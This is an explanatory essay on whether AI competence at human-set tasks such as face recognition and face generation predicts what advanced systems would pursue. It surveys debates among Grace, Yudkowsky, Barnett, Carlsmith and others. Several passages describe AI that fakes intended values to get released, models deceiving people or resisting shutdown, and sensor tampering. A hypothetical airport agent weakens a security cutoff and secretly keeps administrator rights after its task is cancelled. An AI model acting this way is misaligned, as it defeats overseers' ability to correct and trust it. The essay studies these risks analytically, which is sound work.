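# Whether narrow task competence predicts the goals that advanced AI systems would pursue

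## What a task, a capability and a goal are

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one kind of task, such as matching photographs of faces or playing chess. Many narrow systems outdo people at their task. Researchers who study the risks of AI disagree about whether such success is evidence of what a more advanced machine would pursue if it acted with little supervision. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) suggested that machines might learn human values about as closely as they have learned what human faces look like. A common reply is that people set such tasks, choose the categories, supply or approve the labels and decide what to do with the results.

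A task has a measure of success that someone has set, and task competence is how well a system does by that measure. A capability is something a system can do, whether or not it is doing it. "Goal" is harder to define, and part of the disagreement comes from people using the word in different senses.

### How a machine recognises and generates faces

According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025), the engineer Takeo Kanade built the first fully automated face recogniser in 1973. It compared the positions of facial landmarks that Kanade had chosen in advance. Current systems learn from photographs which features to compare.

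Training starts with photographs labelled by identity. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system trained on between 100 and 200 million cropped faces of about 8 million people. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, turns each photograph into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, so each photograph becomes a point in a space. The parameters are random at first, so the positions of the points mean nothing.

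A loss function then scores how badly the points lie, and the training algorithm nudges the parameters to lower that score. Schroff and colleagues used triplets: a photograph *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of somebody else. They wanted every triplet to satisfy

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where f(x) is the vector for photograph x, the double bars measure distance, and α is a margin, which they set at 0.2. In words, two pictures of one person must lie closer together than pictures of two different people, with some room to spare. A triplet that breaks the rule adds its shortfall to the loss, and one that obeys it adds nothing. Most random triplets obey it quite early in training, so the engineers had to pick hard ones. Picking the very hardest could backfire, because the network sometimes collapsed into giving every face the same vector.

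Kim and colleagues report that a different family of losses now dominates. Each identity in the training set gets its own direction in the space, and the loss pushes a photograph towards its own identity's direction and away from the others by a set margin. WebFace42M, a large training set, holds over 42 million images of 2 million people. Software assigned many of the labels in collections like this one by grouping web photographs that looked alike, so it is only loosely true today that people supply the labels, though people still chose "same person" as the relation to learn.

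After training, the system stores a vector for each enrolled person. When a new photograph arrives, the system computes its vector, compares it with the stored ones and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a cutoff. Somebody has to choose that cutoff, and the choice matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an American Civil Liberties Union test in which Amazon's recogniser, at its default cutoff of 80%, matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work.

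Face recognition is very accurate under good conditions. On pairs of mugshots, with a cutoff that lets through one false match in a million, the best system as of 30 March 2026 missed about one true match in 500. Accuracy falls with harder photographs. The best system at identifying mugshots missed about one in 30 when matching kiosk snapshots to visa photographs. The results of a match, such as a phone unlocking or a detective getting a name, always happen outside the network.

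Generating a face takes a different arrangement, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. One network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. Another, the discriminator D, takes an image x and outputs the probability that it came from the real photographs. Both train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

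V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is high when the discriminator, D, assigns high probability to real photographs, and the second is high when D assigns low probability to generated ones. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They prove that, given unlimited network capacity, the contest has a single best solution, in which the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D's best estimate of the probability that any image is real is one half.

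Four years later, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) presented a generator that learned, without labels, to separate pose and identity from details such as freckles. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that people now find faces from such networks hard to detect and often judge them more realistic than real ones. General-purpose image tools can also depict particular celebrities. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* suggests that ChatGPT probably depicts the most famous people best, presumably because their pictures made up more of its training data.

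### Systems that act, and what training leaves behind

A recogniser or a generator produces its output and stops. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose a series of actions. At each step the system receives an observation, such as the screen of a game, and picks an action. The environment sometimes returns a number, called the reward. The training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions that tended to precede a high total reward become more likely. Because later rewards count towards the total, a system can learn to give something up now to gain more later, as a chess player does when sacrificing a piece.

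Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting the network so that it assigns high probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. They then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human approval.

Developers make a coding agent by running the finished model in a loop. When a user asks for a bug fix, the surrounding software sends the model the request and a list of tools it may call. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model marks the job as done. An agent, in this sense, is a system that chooses a series of actions based on their effects.

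In all these cases, the score is used in training. An airport gate computes no triplet loss, and a coding agent at work in a company usually receives no reward. The trained system keeps the parameters that scored well, so the training objective (the number that training pushes up or down) need not be the outcome that the system pursues.

If developers reward a delivery robot for bringing parcels to the mail room, in buildings where the mail room always has a green door, the robot might learn to head for mail rooms or to head for green doors. Its scores in those buildings would be the same either way. Its behaviour would differ in a building where the green door leads to a broom cupboard instead. If the robot steers skilfully to the cupboard, researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, because the robot has kept its skills in the new situation but uses them for an outcome the developers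 did not intend.

People disagree about how common and how large such gaps will be. Grace examines an argument for existential risk in which they are the general result of machine learning, but thinks the gap may well be very small unless training happens to produce a system that only pretends to share the intended goal.

### Three questions that run together

Three separate questions tend to hide inside the claim that AI "has learned" something:

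- Can a machine learn a concept that people use?
- Will it act to bring anything about?
- What will it act for?

Face recognition bears mostly on whether a machine can learn the concept, and it is fairly strong evidence that a machine can. Schroff and colleagues tested their network on about a million images of people who were not in the training data, so it could not have succeeded by memorising a list of faces.

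Whether a system acts is a separate question. A recogniser given a blurred photograph returns a low score and does not look for a better photograph. Grace puts the GPT and DALL-E of 2022 in roughly the same class, as systems that transform an input without trying to bring about any result in the world. Developers have since built coding agents by running later language models in a loop, so a system can begin to act without a change in the kind of network it uses.

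We can know that a system has a concept, and even that it acts, without knowing what goal it pursues. The same face detector can be used in a camera that focuses on faces and in software that blurs them. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which are pursued for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are pursued because they help achieve something else. An autonomous objective is an outcome that a system pursues although no person assigned it in that situation, and it can be final or instrumental. For example, an agent that collects extra passwords because they might speed up a bug fix has an autonomous objective that is instrumental.

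If a sufficiently intelligent machine must also have agency, the questions merge again. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* carries an exchange about whether it must. Defenders of the claim that general intelligence has arrived had argued that humans happen to combine intelligence with autonomy, and that the two should not be conflated. Their critic answers that this misses the concern, because autonomy could be a necessary condition of general intelligence without being the same thing.

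An AI system's success at one task is a poor guide even to its other capabilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They reject the idea of a single scale from less to more intelligent because there are a great many kinds of goal and environment and no principled way to weight them. A high IQ score may go along with wider abilities in people, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

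The same caution applies to sceptics, because a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks broad ability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how researchers at Apple in 2025 added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are old by now, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI in general to have similarly uneven abilities.

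Their definition mentions goals, but the ability to achieve goals is still a capability, and a chess program can have it without wanting to win. They say only in passing, and without argument, that a machine's makers impose its goals. Much of the dispute is about whether this is true of trained agents.

### What it means to have a goal

Under the least demanding definition, which considers only behaviour, a system has a goal if it fairly reliably brings about some outcome. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because it keeps a room near 20 degrees on both mild and cold days. So does a coding agent that gets failing tests to pass across many different projects, though one would have to vary the circumstances to learn whether its goal is working software or only passing tests.

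Whether the face recogniser has a goal depends on which outcomes count. If reliably producing correct similarity scores is enough, then every calculator has goals too, and the word no longer distinguishes some systems from others. If the outcome has to lie in the world beyond the output, the recogniser alone has no goal. A border gate with a recogniser, a barrier and a guard does have one, because together they reliably keep out people who carry someone else's passport.

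Grace examines a much stricter notion, maximising a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected number, given its beliefs. A maximiser's preferences must be consistent. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples has no utility function over fruit. A maximiser must also take every worthwhile opportunity.

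By this standard the thermostat fails badly, because it does not even close a window. Grace puts it at the bottom of a spectrum and puts near the top a machine that would renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. No physical system can reach the very top, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any such system can perform. Grace calls everything below that point a pseudo-agent.

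The recogniser is hardly on the spectrum, as it never weighs one action against another. A coding agent is somewhere in the middle. It can try a second approach when the first one fails, but it can also stop before trying a promising option that would take little effort. Its exact position is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to build measures for it. The position matters because the classic argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seize resources depends on the machine being close to a maximiser. A system can promote an outcome in many situations without searching for new ways to achieve it.

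The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a third account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will do what serves those wants. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well with this method and would miss real patterns without it. He accepted the thermostat as a minimal case and saw no sharp line between it and richer systems. In practice, saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its wiring diagram.

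Describing the face recogniser as having beliefs and goals is unnecessary and misleading. The two vectors and the cutoff determine what it will report, and saying that it wants to find matches would suggest efforts it never makes. Such descriptions are most useful for the coding agent. Nobody can work out the agent's next command from its billions of parameters, but assuming that it wants the tests to pass and thinks the fault is in the date parser often gives a decent guess.

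However, a decent guess is weaker evidence than it looks. The model learned from text by human programmers, so in familiar situations its commands may resemble those of someone with a goal, but in unfamiliar ones they may not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the stranger an intelligence is to us, the more easily we fail to see what it is up to.

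## The view that learning human concepts well is evidence of good goals

The optimistic view of what AI systems will want began as a reply to pessimism about their goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by minds without detailed human values would contain almost nothing of worth.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A machine that had nearly all of our values and enough power to arrange the universe as it liked, but lacked our dislike of repetition, would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A machine that wanted the feelings people enjoy but didn't care what those feelings were about would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. He claimed that more than one value would be ruinous to omit, though not that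 every one would be. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI risk, compares getting most values right to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky thought that even a very intelligent machine would not notice the mistake, because by the machine's own measure there is none. He also denied that every successful mind must develop something like boredom. Any machine has reason to explore its options for a while, since it may find better ones, but it can then settle on the best it has found. In his account, wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans.

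### Grace's argument from faces

Grace answered that you could call human faces fragile in just the same way. Her reply can be laid out in steps:

1. A face without a nose does not look like a typical human face, so leaving out one component ruins the result.
2. Trained generators almost never leave out the nose.
3. Leaving out a whole component is the mistake of someone working from memory, such as a child drawing a face or a person trying to write down everything humans value.
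4. A system fitted to many examples makes small errors instead, and more data makes them smaller.
5. A system that developers train on human values should therefore also make small errors.
6. Small errors in values are probably tolerable.

She supports the claim about noses with eight unselected pictures from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows generated faces. She says almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She guesses that writing values down from memory seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept Yudkowsky's conclusion after the methods changed.

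A toy calculation shows how value can be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense and still survive the errors Grace has in mind. Suppose the worth of a future is n × p, where n and p are the shares of effort that go into novelty and pleasure and add up to 1. An even split is best and gives 0.25. If a machine leaves out novelty, it puts all its effort into pleasure and the future is worth zero. If it instead weights pleasure a little too heavily, by maximising n × p^1.1, it puts about 52% into pleasure and loses only about 0.2% of the achievable worth.

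The calculation assumes that the machine understands what novelty and pleasure are and is wrong only about their relative weight. If its concept of novelty also covered trivial changes, such as different wallpaper behind the same experience, the machine could score well on n and still produce the future Yudkowsky feared.

Grace uses the letter d for the distance between the values developers train for and those the system ends up with. One part of her case that d may be small enough is that it need not be zero. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. If an AI system's values fell within that range, the result should be no worse on average than leaving the future to other people. She also admits that she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. For example, it is unclear whether it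 would be a disaster if a machine valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

The other part is that d may be small. If people learn many of their values from examples, the variation among people comes from a process similar to machine training, and developers could probably make the machine's version more accurate. Grace adds that in everything she has seen AI learn so far, the distance from the real thing is "intuitively small".

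She bases that last point on an impression rather than a measurement. The impression was reasonable in 2022, and generated faces have become more convincing since. The inference from faces to values is weaker. Developers can collect millions of photographs of faces, and anyone can easily see when a generated face is missing a nose. There is no comparable collection of human values, and the most important errors might only appear once a system had far more power than it had in training.

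Grace names two things that could make d larger. The first is that a system trained on a finite number of examples will never learn exactly the intended function. The second, more serious one is that training could produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values so that its developers release it and it can pursue its own. Such a system would behave well in training whatever its real goal was, so its developers could not infer that goal from good scores. Grace accepts that d would then probably be unacceptably large, since the goal could be almost anything. The generated faces are not evidence against this possibility, because an image generator has nothing to gain by pretending.

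### Learned categories in place of programmed goals

Six years before Grace, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) suggested in *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* that neural networks might undermine the usual picture of dangerous AI. He took that picture from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes an AI as a strategic agent that maximises a goal its makers have programmed. Alexander labelled his essay "random uninformed speculation", but unlike Grace's, it includes an argument about how a machine that recognises things might develop goals.

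The argument starts with how children learn the word "bird". A parent points at a sparrow and a raven, and corrects the child about a bat. The child soon sorts new animals well without being able to define the word. Alexander thinks we learn morality in much the same way, from adults who tell us that hitting is bad and sharing is good. A network that is good at forming categories might therefore acquire a moral sense from examples, without anyone having to define morality.

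The standard objection is that the machine might form the wrong category. It could learn that whatever makes people happy is good, and then forcibly inject everyone with heroin. Alexander replies that humans, who learn from similar examples, don't draw this conclusion, though he admits he doesn't know why. A commenter using the name Angra Mainyu raised a different objection, that most people hold some false moral beliefs and a machine would treat their errors as data, like a bird recogniser whose trainers insist that bats are birds and penguins are not.

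Alexander describes an engineer who would say that a network that recognises dogs is a tool, and that a system that wants to find dogs needs some further part. He contrasts this with a biologist's view that the brain uses similar cells for perceiving and for wanting, and that the frontal lobe, which we associate with planning and will, probably evolved from regions that handled the senses in fish. If networks now match our sensory regions because they work in the same way, a modest change might give them motives like ours. Those motives would be a jumble of desires that limit one another. Alexander points out that people want sex without subordinating everything else in their lives to it.

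He also argues that learning what to want is partly a problem of categories. Suppose you say "bark", the dog barks, and you give it a treat. The dog has to work out whether it earned the treat by barking on command, by barking whenever you speak, by barking at all, or by standing next to you. Good categories help it generalise from one treat to a rule, but they don't determine which rule it adopts, because all of those rules are consistent with the treat.

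The biological argument is suggestive at best. Evolution used one kind of tissue both for learning concepts and for pursuing goals, which shows that similar networks can support goals, but not which goals a given training method would produce.

### What language models changed

Language models gave the optimists much better evidence than models trained on faces, because human writing is full of judgements about what is good, fair or cruel, while photographs show only what people look like. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should lead Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI to think alignment is easier than they had expected.

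Barnett's claim is about what MIRI called value identification, which means producing a function that rates how good any outcome is. He agrees that nobody at MIRI doubted that a very advanced AI would understand human values, and he does not say that GPT-4 cares about them. An AI that merely understood our values would not supply such a function, because it might lie or stay silent, but GPT-4 answers when asked. In Barnett's view, it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and developers might soon use a successor's answers as an "adequate" value function.

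Barnett expected the reply that the difficulty was always making a machine care, though he calls this summary a caricature. He quotes a similar statement from Nate Soares of MIRI, who recalled people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and figure out what they value, "but the hard bit is in making it care".

The record that Barnett assembles partly supports both sides. MIRI's 2017 research agenda said that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would not be sufficient, because someone would also have to build it to pursue them. The agenda compared values with pictures of cats, because writing a rule for either by hand looks hopeless but a machine could learn both from examples. The agenda supports Soares, but in a talk the same year he told the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and gets a flooded room because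 his instruction left out most of what he cared about. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and he treated choosing the objective and connecting the machine to it as separate problems that both needed work.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 did so early, and said that this changed some of their models. The timing matters for Barnett's argument because if machines had learned to understand us only once they were too powerful to correct, developers could not have used that understanding in training.

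A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that people around 2015 had worried about machines that would carry out an instruction to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This is better evidence about goals than a good answer to a moral question, because it concerns what a system does. But a model could usually do what the user meant either because its goal is to help users or because it produces whatever its trainers would have approved of.

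### Why human text might shape motives too

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He was about to join the AI developer Anthropic when he wrote it, but he was speaking for himself.

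A language model first learns to predict human writing, which already takes some grasp of ideas such as helpfulness and honesty. The model therefore has these concepts before developers start to reward helpful and honest behaviour, and Carlsmith thinks this order makes its motives more likely to form around them.

Carlsmith contrasts this with evolution, the comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares favour. Natural selection promoted whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet people do not generally want to spread their genes as widely as possible, and many use contraception. He observes that evolution could not make us want that directly, because until recently no human had the concept of genetic fitness. It produced substitute desires instead, such as hunger and lust. AI developers, by contrast, can aim at a concept that their system already has.

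Quintin Pope reaches a similar conclusion in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He expects AI systems to fall within a small region of the space of possible minds, near human minds, partly because they learn from text that people wrote.

Carlsmith also offers some evidence. Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can interpret, although he warns that they are more likely to notice and report those than the ones they can't interpret. Fairly simple training has produced assistants that behave well even in situations somewhat unlike their training. He complains that pessimists count only the failures, treating Sydney, Microsoft's erratic 2023 Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard without treating the scarcity of similar cases since as a sign that it is easy. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have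 mostly done so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task or staying helpful. As of November 2025, he knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he said this could change fast.

Goals that we can understand are not necessarily good. A model that deceives its users to finish a task, for example, has an entirely human motive. Carlsmith is also less confident than this part of his essay suggests. He finds it quite plausible that today's models would turn out to have very strange motives if we understood them properly, and he describes some of their written reasoning as creepy.

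Carlsmith's fallback argument is that motives can be somewhat strange and still safe. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If schmonesty still rules out lying where lying would be dangerous, the difference does no harm. Two honest people would also disagree about some far-fetched examples. Unlike Grace, who doubts that slightly wrong values would ruin the future, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that they would if a machine pursued them over the long term with enormous power. He instead recommends building machines that follow instructions and refuse to seize power.

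### From having a concept to acting on it

The view as a whole depends on four claims:

- Training on human examples gives a system accurate concepts of what people value.
- Developers reward behaviour that fits those concepts.
- The system comes to pursue what those concepts describe, rather than something else that would have earned the same rewards.
- It continues to do so in situations unlike its training.

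Face generators and GPT-4's moral judgement support the claim that AI systems can learn human concepts accurately. Inferring that a system will act on a value because it represents that value requires a second claim, about what the system comes to pursue. Grace largely assumes this second claim when she treats values as one more thing for a network to learn, but it fails for the systems she makes an exception for, those that pretend. Barnett sets the question aside. Carlsmith defends the second claim most directly, arguing that concepts a system learns early are more likely to shape its motives.

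That argument gives us some reason to expect human-like motives over alien ones. It gives much less reason to expect honesty over another human idea, such as telling examiners what they want to hear. That idea is also common in human writing, and a model presumably learns it early too. Like Alexander's dog, a model rewarded for an honest answer could have been following either rule. The inference to honesty holds only if something in training favours honesty even where both rules earn the same reward.

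## The view that tasks set by people reveal little about what a machine would pursue

Grace inferred from machine-generated faces that machines might learn human values about as well as they learn what faces look like. A natural reply is that people set the task of making faces, so success at it shows little about what a machine would pursue for itself.

Writers usually make this reply in fragments. Fiddler AI's *Artificial intelligence isn’t human*, a post on a company blog, points out that people define the goal in face recognition and that the labels come from outside the system, including the label for whether two faces match. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* disputes the views of critical rationalists, admirers of the philosopher Karl Popper. Its author takes them to hold that today's machine learning is a program following a pre-set algorithm to solve a pre-set problem.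 The full argument has to be pieced together from such remarks and from the authors discussed below:

1. In a task such as face recognition, people supply the category, the labels, the measure of success and the use of the output.
2. An autonomous objective can show itself only where people have left some of those things open.
3. A system's score on such a task would therefore be about the same whatever it would pursue if left to choose, and even if it would pursue nothing.
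4. So a high score is weak evidence about autonomous objectives.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second, and a recogniser would match passports equally well under every hypothesis about what it would pursue.

The argument combines two objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that the machine learns its categories from people's labels, so it may classify unlabelled cases differently than people would. The second is that people also decide what the machine uses those categories for, so we could not tell what it would pursue even if it had learned them perfectly.

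### Borrowed categories

The idea that a machine could get its motives from face recognition predates the networks that made it look feasible. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine, Hibbard (2001) proposed a two-stage plan. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the result into more intelligent machines as the machines' basic emotion, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. On a slide titled *Super-intelligent Machines Must Love All Humans*, he wrote that the machines should have emotions rather than laws and should want us to be happy and prosper.

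Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would read expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by such pictures. He said Yudkowsky should not assume a version of the plan so poor that it could not make distinctions trivial to humans. Yudkowsky set out to refute this last point in *Magical Categories* (2008).

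Telling two images apart is trivial because their pixels differ. Deciding which category a new image belongs to is much harder, because nothing in the image marks its category. For example, if an image has three pixels, each black or white, there are 2³ = 8 possible images. A concept assigns a yes or a no to each image, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. If a teacher labels five of the images, eight concepts still fit every label, and they split evenly between yes and no on each unlabelled image. Yudkowsky's example uses black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

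How a learner classifies a new case therefore depends not only on the labels it was trained on but also on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of learning an unintended rule with a story he had never been able to trace. In the story, Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 further photographs perfectly. But at the Pentagon it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather.

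Taking more photographs in the same way would not have helped, but photographing both scenes in all kinds of weather might have. More fundamentally, Yudkowsky argues that the correct boundary depends on what the labeller wants. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard would exclude a molecular smiley face because he does not want a galaxy full of them. That preference determines where the boundary belongs, but it may never have affected the label of any training photograph, because none of them included such a case.

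New technology keeps producing cases that earlier examples do not cover. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support was bitterly disputed in public. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody labelling them would have needed to think about life support. He concludes that the real problem is "one of communication", since people cannot fully convey a category such as "good" through examples.

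Later readers have disagreed about whether this was fair to Hibbard. In one way it was unfair, because he had proposed happiness, which he wanted machines to detect in voices and posture as well as faces, and a smiley face is a far cruder target. Yudkowsky also underestimated what networks could learn from examples. He mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, but strong chess programs now rely on networks that learned from games or positions, usually combined with a search through possible moves. The comparison with chess is somewhat too favorable to Hibbard's plan, because the rules of chess determine who has won every finished game, including games unlike any before, and there is no equivalent test for happiness.

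Yudkowsky's reply was also stronger than its critics allow. He went on to suppose that the machine's concept of a smile covered exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard revised his plan so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then manufacture things that expressed agreement.

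In the permanent-smile case the machine recognises smiles perfectly, so Hibbard's point about accuracy doesn't help. The plan fails because a smile was only a sign of what he wanted. The exchange doesn't settle whether the same would happen with a much better concept of happiness.

### A language model's answer about smiley faces

Language models reopened the dispute. Around 2024, a critic of Yudkowsky asked a language model about the case of the molecular smiley faces, and it answered as a person would. The critic concluded that we learn little from counting possible concepts, because real networks have inductive biases that lead them close to the human concept.

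Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that a machine that wanted only high ratings from people would have given the same answer. Others objected that this reply assumes today's models aim at ratings, which is disputed. They added that a model that can predict what people will rate highly must already have learned what people count as a "smile", which is easier to learn.

The answer is good evidence that a network can learn the boundary, though slightly weaker than it looks. People had been discussing molecular smiley faces online for well over a decade, and the model was probably trained on some of those discussions. A borderline case that nobody had written about would be a better test.

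The model's answer is very weak evidence about what it would bring about, because a model that cared about people and a model that cared only about ratings would both reject the smiley faces when asked. The answer therefore helps address the complaint about borrowed categories but does almost nothing to address the complaint about borrowed direction.

### Knowing what people want without acting on it

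People at MIRI have long compared a dangerous machine to a genie that knows what you meant by your wish and doesn't care. In a version that *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes to Yudkowsky, programmers give a superintelligent machine the goal of making humans happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The humans protest. The machine understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it carries on because the programmers never made it want what they want.

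The machine in the story understands happiness. Some critics miss this when they answer that a machine so confused about happiness would be too stupid to be dangerous. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to rob the victim.

People who tell the genie story argue that the programmers could not simply tell the machine to adopt their real values once it was clever enough to work them out. The programmers would have to write that instruction into an early version of the machine, which would not yet understand it. They would therefore need some stand-in for "our real values", and the mature machine would pursue the stand-in. Even when it could explain their error, it would have no reason to correct it.

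This reply assumes that developers fix the goal before the machine understands much. Language models, as Carlsmith emphasises, gain the understanding first, so developers can try to use it while they can still change the system. Soares's remark that the hard part is making a machine care then becomes the more practical question of whether developers can aim a system at a concept it already has.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, doubt that present methods can reliably make a system pursue its best understanding of what people want, rather than a substitute produced by training. They accept that a system might know it is not doing what people want, but they think this would not matter unless developers could make it act on that understanding. They borrow an example in which a system tampers with the sensors so that everything looks fine.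 If trainers reward whatever looks good to them, tampering gets the same reward as real success, even if the system can tell the two apart perfectly.

If a system needs an accurate concept of what people value to pursue it reliably, a rough estimate of the chance of a good outcome is the chance that the system has the concept, multiplied by the chance that it aims at the concept if it has it. If these chances are 50% and 20%, the chance of a good outcome is 10%. If impressive moral judgement from language models raises the chance of an accurate concept to 95%, the result nearly doubles to 19%, but it cannot exceed 20% without further reason to think that systems aim at the concept. Someone who had put the chance of aiming at 90% would move from 45% to about 86%.

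The numbers are invented, but they explain why reasonable people reacted so differently to GPT-4. People had reason to become much more hopeful if they had worried mainly about whether machines could learn our values, but not if they had worried mainly about aiming. The numbers also show that the argument from human-set tasks is too strong if it treats competence at those tasks as irrelevant, because competence removes one obstacle to good goals. How much that helps depends on how large the other obstacle is.

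### An airport gate and an airport queue

Suppose an airport installs a gate that compares each traveller's face with their passport photo. Later the managers give an AI agent access to the airport's computer systems and tell it to shorten the queue. People set both tasks, but the agent makes many choices that people make for the gate.

| Choice | Face-matching gate | Agent told to shorten the queue |
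|---|---|---|
| What to aim at | Engineers chose the relation "same person" | Managers chose a shorter queue, and the agent works out what else they care about |
| How to measure success | Engineers chose the loss and the accuracy tests | Managers chose a camera that counts people, and the agent decides whether to trust it |
| What to learn from | Engineers chose the photographs, and people or software labelled them | Developers chose the training tasks, which probably did not include this airport |
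| What information to use | Officials specified two photographs | The agent decides which rotas, timetables and records to open |
| How to balance one error against another | Officials set the cutoff for a match | The agent weighs waiting time against security wherever no rule settles it |
| What to do with the result | Officials decided that a match opens the gate and a mismatch calls an officer | The agent changes rotas, redirects travellers or edits settings |
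| What to do about an obstacle | An officer deals with a blurred photograph | The agent asks for help, gives up or looks for another way |
| When to stop | The gate stops after each comparison | The agent judges when the queue is short enough |

The cutoff is the clearest example of how a choice can pass from people to a machine. If the gate fails to recognise one honest traveller in 500, an airport with 20,000 travellers a day will send 40 of them to an officer. A lower cutoff would send fewer and shorten the queue, but it would let more impostors through. Officials balanced those errors when they set up the gate. An agent that can edit the gate's settings could change the cutoff, and people may not have thought to forbid that. It could also move the queue around a corner, out of the camera's view, which is a small version of the tampering that Jenner and Treutlein describe.

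If the agent lowered the cutoff, it would still be pursuing the shorter queue its managers asked for, though by a means they would have rejected. That alone would not show that it had an objective of its own. If it also gave itself administrator rights over the baggage and staffing systems so that nobody could reverse its changes, it would be pursuing something nobody had assigned, though perhaps only because this helped shorten the queue. If it hid those rights and kept them after the managers had cancelled the task, the goal of shortening the queue would no longer explain its behaviour, and the explanation would have to be some other objective or a badly learned habit.

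The gate's error rate could be the same in all of these cases, so a buyer could not use the gate's accuracy at matching faces to predict whether the agent would take extra rights.

### What the argument does to pessimism

The argument undermines pessimistic inferences from narrow systems as much as optimistic ones. The network in the tank story learned the wrong category, but it had no goal of producing clouds. A faulty smile detector could lead to a galaxy of smiley faces only if it were connected to a system that chose long series of actions to make the detector's output high. We can infer something from the detector's mistakes about what such a system might aim at, but nothing about whether today's methods would produce a system that pursued anything so relentlessly.

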